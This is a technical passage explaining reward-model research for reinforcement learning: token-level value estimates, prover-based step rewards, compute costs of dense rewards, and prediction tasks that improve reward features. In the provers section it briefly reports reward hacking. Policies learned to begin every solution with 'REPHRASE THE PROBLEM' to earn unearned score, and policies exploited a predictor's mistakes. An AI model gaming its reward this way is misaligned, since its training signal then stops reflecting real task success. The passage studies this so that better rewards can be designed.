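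$$L_{\text{lookahead}}=\sum_{k<K}\big(r_k-\bar r_K\big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1}-\bar r_k\big)^2.$$

The bar means that training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts the earlier score to match it.

The lookahead term is smallest, on average, when $r_k$ equals the expected final score given the text so far. Suppose 60% of the continuations of a half-finished answer lead to a final score of 3 and the rest to −2. If the network outputs $f$ at the halfway point, the expected penalty is

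$$0.6\,(3-f)^2+0.4\,(-2-f)^2=(f-1)^2+6.$$

The best output is 1, the average final score. The 6 is the variance of the final score, which no choice of $f$ can reduce.

The smoothness term reaches the same result one token at a time. The output before the last token settles at the average of the possible final scores, weighted by the probability of each next token. The output before that settles at the weighted average of those averages, and so on back to the start, so each output equals the average final score from that point. This requires treating the later output in each pair as a fixed target. If training could move both, every output would settle halfway between the previous one and the expected next one.

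The two terms match the two standard ways of learning values in reinforcement learning. *Monte Carlo* learning compares an estimate with the reward that eventually followed, and *temporal-difference* learning compares it with the estimate one step later. When the walker goes from 3 to 4 to 5 and collects the reward, Monte Carlo learning moves the estimates for cells 3 and 4 towards 1. One-step temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for cell 4 towards 1, but moves the estimate for cell 3 only towards the current estimate for cell 4.

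TCRM is never given a true reward, so it uses its own score for the complete answer as the target. If that score is biased towards long answers, for example, the scores for earlier tokens will be too.

### What the intermediate scores predict

Nikulkov trained reward models on a public set of preference pairs and tested them on held-out pairs. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred answer higher when given only the first half of each answer and when given both answers in full.

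| Starting model | Ordinary, halfway | TCRM, halfway | Ordinary, complete | TCRM, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

For the largest model, halfway accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9% without reducing accuracy on complete answers. The model could then judge half an answer nearly as well as a whole one, so the differences between preferred and rejected answers in this dataset must usually appear early. Some of these differences may be stylistic, but the ability to judge partial answers carried over to other data about as well as ordinary scoring did. A Llama model trained on these pairs and tested on a different dataset, UltraFeedback, was right 71.1% of the time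 halfway through an answer and 75.4% at the end.

The scores can also show where a mistake is. When an answer listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the later numbers were correct.

Finding errors in mathematical solutions is harder. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. Its average F1 score on ProcessBench was 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the best earlier method using only outcome labels. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. Size explains little of this gap, because a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as the larger one scored 73.5. The training data matter a lot, since TCRM scored only 23.7 when trained on general preference pairs.

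Part of the gap probably arises because ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, whereas TCRM estimates whether the final answer will be right. A mistake that writers usually notice and fix barely lowers that estimate, while a correct step towards a dead end can lower it a lot.

### The value depends on who continues

The expected final score is an average over the tokens still to come, so it depends on the policy that generates them, as Nikulkov points out. The value of a cell in the corridor likewise depends on who walks on from there. TCRM estimates the score as if the rest of an answer will come from the same mix of sources as its training data. Once a developer uses the scores to train a policy, that policy's continuations change and the estimates can go out of date.

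PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, normally trains a separate network to estimate values while it trains the policy. In Nikulkov's experiment, replacing that network with a frozen TCRM cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the policy scored about as well on an independent reward model. The experiment was a single pass through the prompts with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much a policy can change before the frozen estimates become too inaccurate to train it well.

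The estimates are also imperfect on the original data, where high intermediate scores tended to rise further by the end of the answer and low ones tended to fall further. True conditional expectations would not show this pattern, so TCRM's intermediate scores are not extreme enough.

### When continuations cannot tell a good step from a bad one

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a developer can estimate the value of a partial solution directly by sampling several continuations and counting how many reach that answer. But whose continuations should they be? This was the subject of Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*. They call the policy that writes the continuations the *prover*, $\mu$, and the policy in training the *base policy*, $\pi$. Let $V^\mu(s)$ be the prover's chance of success from partial solution $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ its chance after the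 base policy adds step $a$. The step's *progress* is the prover's advantage:

$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s).$$

A prover that can solve the problem from any starting point has a success rate of 1 before and after every step, so even a blunder counts as zero progress. A prover that always fails has a success rate of 0 throughout, so every step again scores zero. The reward is known in both cases, unlike in the earlier argument about policies that ignore an unknown reward, but the continuations give no information about the step.

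One way to vary a prover's strength is to let the base policy make $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the base policy succeeds with probability $Q$, this best-of-$K$ prover succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-Q)^K.$$

Suppose the base policy is equally likely to take a good step or a bad one. It succeeds 10% of the time after the good step and 2% of the time after the bad step, so its chance of success before the step is 6%.

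| Prover | Success after good step | Success after bad step | Progress of good step | Progress of bad step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($K=1$) | 10% | 2% | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Middling ($K=16$) | 81% | 28% | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Strong ($K=256$) | 100% | 99.4% | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The middling prover separates the two steps by 54 percentage points, the weak one by 8, and the strong one by less than 1. The best prover strength depends on the problem. If the base policy's chances were 60% and 30% instead, the best-of-16 prover would succeed at least 99.7% of the time after either step, so it would be too strong to be useful.

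### Why the policy's own advantages add nothing

The weak prover in the table is the base policy itself, and its scores do separate the steps. They still add nothing to training beyond what the outcome reward provides. Reinforcement learning with the outcome reward changes the policy in the direction

$$g=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\;Q^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

with the average taken over the steps the policy takes. Subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state leaves $g$ unchanged, because the probabilities of all the steps add up to 1:

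$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla 1=0.$$

So replacing $Q^\pi$ with $A^\pi=Q^\pi-V^\pi$ gives the same $g$. If the developer now adds the policy's own progress as an extra reward with weight $\alpha$, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,(Q^\pi+\alpha A^\pi)\big]=(1+\alpha)\,g.$$

The direction stays the same and only the length changes, which a higher learning rate would also achieve. Sampling many continuations can still reduce the noise in the estimate of $g$, but it cannot change the direction of $g$.

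### What a separate prover adds

With a different prover, the score for each step becomes $Q^\pi+\alpha A^\mu$. Consider a small update that raises the log-probability of each step in proportion to this score. To first order, the base policy's chance of success from a given state then rises in proportion to

$$\operatorname{Var}(A^\pi)+\alpha\operatorname{Cov}(A^\pi,A^\mu),$$

where the variance and covariance are over the steps the base policy might take. The first term is the gain from the outcome reward alone. The prover adds to it only if its scores differ between steps and tend to agree with the base policy's own prospects. In the example, with $\alpha=1$, the outcome reward alone gives 0.0016. The weak prover raises this to 0.0032, the middling one to 0.0124 and the strong one to only 0.0017.

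Setlur and colleagues state a different result, that variation in the prover's scores guarantees improvement even where the base policy's chances of success hardly vary. Their proof reverses a sign between two lines, and the direct calculation above has no term for that variation alone. Their practical advice still holds, because the covariance is large only when the prover's scores vary between steps and broadly match the base policy's chances of success.

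A best-of-$K$ prover ranks steps in the same order as $Q$, since its success rate always rises with $Q$. But it enlarges the differences between steps where the base policy rarely succeeds and shrinks them where success is already likely.

### Experiments with provers

Setlur and colleagues first tried a toy task in which a policy had to produce a hidden five-token sequence. When they added progress under a medium-strength prover to the outcome reward, the policy reached 100% success in 350 iterations, about ten times as fast as with the outcome reward alone. Much weaker and much stronger provers gave progress scores near zero and did not help.

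They then worked with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark. They trained a network to predict the prover's progress instead of sampling continuations throughout, and used its predictions to guide beam search, which extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the most promising. This gave over 8% higher accuracy than sampling complete solutions and picking the best with an outcome model. For the smallest model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

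In reinforcement learning, adding a reward for progress raised accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone, and the 2-billion-parameter policy matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations. Earlier attempts with automatic step rewards had gained only 1–2%. The weakest model was the best prover for both trained policies, so the benefit did not come from imitating a stronger model.

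When policies were rewarded for a strong prover's chance of success, $Q^\mu$, instead of its progress, they learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This step earned a high score because a strong prover is likely to succeed after it, even though the prover would have been just as likely to succeed without it.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, put this difference on a firmer footing. They proved that *any* policy's advantage can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best, while $Q$-values can favour a worse one. For text, the proof takes one line. The prover's chance after one step is its chance before the next, so the progress over a whole solution adds up to

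$$\sum_h A^\mu(s_h,a_h)=\text{outcome}-V^\mu(s_1).$$

The last term is the same for every solution to the problem, so this is another case of potential shaping. If the prover always succeeds, the final step gets all the credit, since a wrong answer there reduces the chance of success from 1 to 0.

The sum also shows that the choice of prover would not matter, on average, if the update credited each step with all the progress that followed it. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, so the prover can change the direction of the update and the general guarantee is lost. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the condition for safety, which is that every action with the highest total step reward must also be best for the outcome. The condition fails even if a worse action only ties for the highest reward.

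### Counting the cost of the continuations

The reported sixfold speed-up counts only iterations of reinforcement learning. It leaves out the large amount of computation used earlier to generate training data for the progress predictor. For each base policy, Setlur and colleagues collected over 300,000 partial solutions and sampled 20 continuations from each, or about six million continuations.

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) included the tokens used for scoring in their comparison. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each stretch of text with the change in success rate across it. The continuations made up 91% of all tokens generated. The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

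| What the two methods had in equal amounts | Accuracy of step rewards relative to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Training updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 points |

For the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the step-reward method made 50. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four narrowed the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time.

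The continuations in this experiment came from the policy being trained. In that case, theory predicts less noisy updates but no new update direction, which fits the small gain per update. The experiment does not test a separate prover, whose compute a developer could spread over several training runs. It does cast doubt on any result measured only per training step, such as the finding in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) that a language model's judgements of the reasoning helped Qwen3-8B learn mathematics in fewer steps.

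Training a network to predict success avoids sampling during reinforcement learning, but the network makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a solution in which the policy wrongly assumed four variables were equal and then reasoned fluently to the wrong maximum. The solution's steps still scored 0.736 on average. They subtract the average score of all the wrong solutions to the same problem, here 0.643, which leaves a bonus of only 0.093. Wrong solutions are then rewarded relative to one another, and their bonuses sum to zero.

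With this correction, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of MATH-500, compared with 69.7% when trained on outcomes with twice as many sampled solutions per problem. Subtracting only from the wrong solutions removes a real push towards wrong answers. That is a better reason for the subtraction than the one Rezaei Ravari and colleagues give, which is that it reduces noise without changing the average update. Their argument would hold if they subtracted the same amount from every solution.

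### When nobody can return to the same state

Sampling several continuations from one point is easy for text, because a computer can restore any partial answer exactly. A robot that has knocked over a cup cannot return to the moment before and try again. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, therefore use only complete attempts, each labelled as a success or a failure. They train a network to tell which of the two groups a state and action came from, and reward the robot with

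$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{out}}(s)+\lambda\,\operatorname{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right).$$

Here $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ measure how common the state and action are among successes and failures. Clipping keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term.

This is a density ratio with failed attempts as the decoys. It therefore ranks actions by their odds of success, as the score trained on a policy's checked errors does. In the corridor with the reward on the right, three-quarters of the coin-tosser's successful walks start with a step right, compared with a quarter of the failed ones. Before weighting, a first step right scores log 3, or about 1.1, and a first step left scores −1.1. No walker has to return to cell 3 for a second attempt to get this estimate,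 but it still depends on the policies that produced the recorded attempts, because it reflects their odds of success.

Tsao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, with ratios calculated from simple counts, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises success. Once success has become impossible, every further step earns the minimum, $-\lambda\beta$, because no successful attempt contains such a step. A path that still leads to success earns at least as much at every step, plus 1 for completing the task. The best policy may therefore take longer than necessary, but it still succeeds whenever success is possible. In a random environment, a bad action can appear in successful attempts by luck, so the proof no longer applies.

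The method still worked well on robots. In 16 simulated kitchen tasks, training with it was faster than with the outcome reward alone or with several other automatic step rewards, and success rates generally rose above 80%. A real robot arm trained with it also passed 80% on three tasks: placing an object in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With the outcome reward alone, the arm did not improve at the first two tasks. A person judged whether each attempt by the real arm had succeeded, so the reward still came from human labels.

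Both groups of examples have to keep growing as the policy changes. In the kitchen tasks, a variant that kept only the robot's early successes as positive examples learned less well. The failed attempts in the comparison group matter too. When Tsao and colleagues replaced some of them with successful ones in a simpler simulated task, learning slowed, and the more they replaced, the slower it became.

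## Prediction as an extra task that improves the reward model's features

A developer can also keep prediction and scoring separate by training the network to predict what comes next and training an output layer on top of it to learn the reward from human comparisons. This can help even when the recordings come from a policy that ignores the reward. Such recordings provably contain no information about where the reward is, but they can show which situations lead to the same outcome, so a label for one of those situations also applies to the others.

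### One label for a hundred buttons

Suppose the walker in the corridor moves by pressing one of 100 buttons. Each button sends the walker straight to one end, and you can't tell which end from the button's number. In the recordings, the walker presses buttons at random. The recordings include where the walker goes but not where the reward is.

A network that learns only from comparisons has to learn about each button separately. If a person correctly says that button 12 is better than button 57, the network gets information about those two buttons, but its scores for the other 98 are still guesses. Covering all 100 buttons takes at least 50 comparisons.

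A network that has learned where each button leads needs only one label to rank them all. If a person prefers button 12, which goes right, to button 57, which goes left, then the reward is on the right, and every button that goes right is good. If the person picks the better button only 88% of the time, one label gives the network an 88% chance of ranking all the buttons correctly, and the majority of three labels gives it a 96% chance.

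The network starts with 100 bits of uncertainty, one for whether each button is good. The recordings remove 99 of them. The remaining bit is which end has the reward, so before the first label, each button still has a 50% chance of being good.

### REED

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, tested this idea on simulated robots with a method called REED. They expected people to judge actions by their outcomes, so they wanted actions with similar outcomes to get similar scores.

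The network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, $z$. One small layer uses $z$ to predict the network's own encoding of the next state, and another turns $z$ into a reward. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The policy acts, and every transition (a state, an action and the next state) goes into a store.
2. Every 20,000 or 30,000 steps, the network practises predicting the next state on transitions from the whole store.
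3. A teacher compares new pairs of segments, chosen because three copies of the reward model disagree about them most. The reward model then trains on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. The policy continues training on the updated reward.

With a budget of 50 labels, the teacher judges five pairs per cycle, while the prediction task uses every step the policy has taken. Because the network receives the action as an input, it learns from this task how the environment responds rather than which actions the policy prefers.

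REED has two versions. One trains the network to make the predicted encoding $\hat y$ point in the same direction as the true one, $y$, by minimising $-\cos(\hat y, y)$. A network can minimise this loss perfectly by giving every state the same encoding, but then the features are useless. The other, contrastive version trains the network to pick out the true next state from among decoys, which is impossible if all the encodings are the same.

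The table compares REED with PEBBLE, the method it extends. A score of 1 means the policy collected as much true reward during training as a policy trained on the true reward. The ranges cover the two versions of REED.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.21 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.38 | 0.65–0.83 | 0.56 |
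| Running cheetah | 0.35 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.86 |

With 50 labels, REED matched PEBBLE's 500-label score on the four-legged walker, but its better version reached only 89% of that score on the two-legged walker and 81% on the cheetah. This is still a large saving in labels, though Metcalf and colleagues' summary that 50 labels match 500 does not hold for the last two tasks. The teacher was a program that compared segments by their true reward, so the experiment does not show how well REED works with people.

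Wrong labels reduced the benefit. When the teacher got 10% of its 50 labels wrong, the contrastive version's gain over PEBBLE fell from 0.45 to 0.09 on the four-legged walker, and it also fell on the other two tasks. This may be because, as with the buttons, good features make the reward model generalize as widely from a wrong label as from a right one.

### Was it the prediction?

REED also changed the network's design, encoding the state and the action separately before combining them. Metcalf and colleagues therefore ran the new network without the prediction task. The table shows the results with the contrastive version and a teacher that made no mistakes.

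| Task | Labels | Original network | New network | New network with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Four-legged walker | 250 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweeping an object into place | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The paper concludes that the new design does not explain the gains. The results on the walking tasks support this, but on the two robot-arm tasks the new design produced the whole gain and adding the prediction task reduced it. In those two tasks, consecutive observations look much alike, so the network learns little from predicting the next state.

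A second control replaced next-state prediction with a task that doesn't involve time, in which the network matched a camera image to an altered copy of itself. Averaged over five label counts, this task produced about a third of REED's gain on the two-legged walker, 60% on the four-legged one and nearly all of it on the cheetah, where no method did well from images. Part of REED's benefit therefore comes from training on extra images, and the rest from learning how one state leads to the next.

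### Language reward models

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, adapted the idea to text. Their extra task compares the network's features $h$ at different tokens. It makes the features of an earlier token $i$ and a later token $j$ in the preferred answer more alike, and those of a token $m$ in the preferred answer and a token $n$ in the rejected answer less alike:

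$$L_C=-\log\sigma\big(\cos(h_i,h_j)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\cos(h_m,h'_n)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $h'$ marks the rejected answer. Training minimises this loss together with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that the features partway through an answer indicate whether it is likely to end well.

On math problems, the probability of scoring a correct solution above an incorrect one rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks whose training problems the model had seen, and by an average of 0.04 on five others. Accuracy on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. Policies trained with the new reward model solved 1.7 percentage points more problems on average than those trained with an ordinary one.

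The extra task reuses the labels that show which answer people preferred, so these gains are not evidence that unlabelled continuations help. To find out how much of the gain comes from prediction alone, a developer could run the task with the two answers' roles assigned at random.

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, did use unlabelled text. Their reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses, then outputs "A" or "B" for the better one. Before it sees any preference labels, it learns to write both responses itself, by minimising

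$$-\log\pi(y_a\mid x)-\log\pi(y_b\mid x,y_a).$$

The pairs in this stage are not labelled with the better response, and the two responses can appear in either order, so the model cannot learn from them which one to choose. A second stage trains it on 400,000 labelled pairs.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for a similar model trained only on the labels. Leaving out only the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points, so most of the gain came from the unlabelled responses. Leaving out only the second term of the formula, which has the model write one response after seeing the other, lowered the score by 1.9 points.

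Wang and colleagues also report that GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy with only 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. But GRAM had already trained on 400,000 general preference labels, so it needed fewer labels only for the new task. Another experiment better isolates the effect of the unlabelled text, because every model in it trained on the same 5,000 comparisons of summaries and no other labels.

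| Unlabelled responses in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs without summaries | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs with some summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

### Later work

GRAM's successor, *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025), instead has the model judge the unlabelled pairs itself and then train on those judgements. The judgements depend on what the model learned from earlier labels, and its mistakes can spread from one round to the next, a risk the paper acknowledges.

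In robotics and control, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) goes further than REED by learning the long-run consequences of actions before any preferences arrive. It builds on the *successor measure* $M^\pi$, which records how much time a policy will spend in each future state, with later visits discounted. The value of an action under any reward $r$ is then a weighted sum:

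$$Q^\pi_r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

An observer who doesn't know where the reward is can still learn how often the coin-tosser reaches each end of the corridor from each cell. One label showing which end is better is then enough to work out the value of every cell.

Much of the 2026 work on language agents applies the extra task to the policy instead of the reward model. *ECHO* (2026) trains a terminal agent to predict the terminal's output as well as complete its task. This output often includes error messages, so the prediction target can itself contain signs of success or failure. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes two other methods, PaW and DGS-WM, that also train the policy to predict.

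### Where the features fall short

The network learns only about situations that appear in the recordings. If the person in the button example presses only ten buttons, the network learns nothing about the other 90. An expert who always presses the same good button is even less useful for learning features, though a single press shows an observer who knows about the expertise where the reward is. Random presses show what all the buttons do but reveal nothing about the reward. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the features' dependence on the recorded behavior in a simplified setting, where the learned features reflect the transitions of the policy that gathered the data.

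Irrelevant detail can also displace useful information from the features. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) studies networks that compress the change between two video frames into a short code and use it to predict the second frame. When a video plays in the background, the code has to describe the background as well as the robot. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) found that, in a linear model, labelling the robot's action in 1% of the data was enough to fix this problem. A few preference labels might do the same for a reward model trained on both the labels and prediction.

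A prediction task can also require too few features. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which trained reward features on several such tasks before REED did, notes that a network can infer an agent's action between two frames from the agent's movement alone. It therefore added the task of predicting the next state, which also requires features of the surroundings.

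Even accurate features may leave out what the reward depends on. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes methods that fit a new reward as a weighted sum of features learned in advance. These methods guarantee the best policy only if the reward can be written as such a sum. If the person cares about how loudly a button clicks, features that record only where the button leads cannot express this, however many labels the person provides. This is consistent with the results of *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), which used a similar extra task to train value estimates and found it crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

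### Telling better features from information about the reward

An experiment can separate the two by training the same network with and without the prediction task, and with and without labels. For the buttons, with one correct comparison as the label, the expected share of buttons judged correctly is:

| | No labels | One label |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction task | 50% | 51% |
| Prediction task | 50% | 100% |

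The prediction task helps only when there is a label, so it helps by improving the model's features. If it had scored above 50% without labels, that would have meant the recordings or the starting network contained information about the reward.

The no-label condition needs a rule, fixed in advance, for turning the network's output into a score. A linear output layer with random weights won't work, because reversing the sign of its weights reverses every ranking. Its average accuracy is therefore 50%, whatever the features contain.

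The starting network also matters. Wang and colleagues report that GRAM still performed comparably when they skipped its second stage and prompted it for a verdict. But it began as an instruction-tuned Llama model, which had already learned a good deal about what people prefer. Running the same prompt on that model before the first stage would show how much the unlabelled responses added. The untrained reward model provided a similar baseline in the web-text experiments.

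Comparisons that test whether the prediction task helps must also keep the inputs the same, as *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) illustrates. In one task, agents had to track a hidden state, which an extra symbol revealed 10% of the time. Agents trained on the reward alone, without the symbol, had struggled. Agents that saw the symbol and also practised predicting it earned a reward of 0.93, but those that only saw it earned 0.90, so most of the improvement came from seeing the symbol. Practising prediction helped more on unfamiliar inputs, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

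Varying the number of labels gives further evidence. Better features should matter less as labels accumulate, because the network eventually learns the same things from the labels. In REED, the contrastive version's lead on the two-legged walker shrank from 0.41 with 50 labels to 0.05 with 1,000, and the cheetah results followed the same pattern. On the four-legged walker the lead was still 0.36 with 2,000 labels, so the prediction task may have helped there in a way that more labels could not easily replace.

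A developer could also reverse every label. If the prediction task has only improved the features, the network should learn the reversed reward as quickly as the original. If it learns the reversed reward more slowly, it was already biased towards the original before it was trained on any labels.
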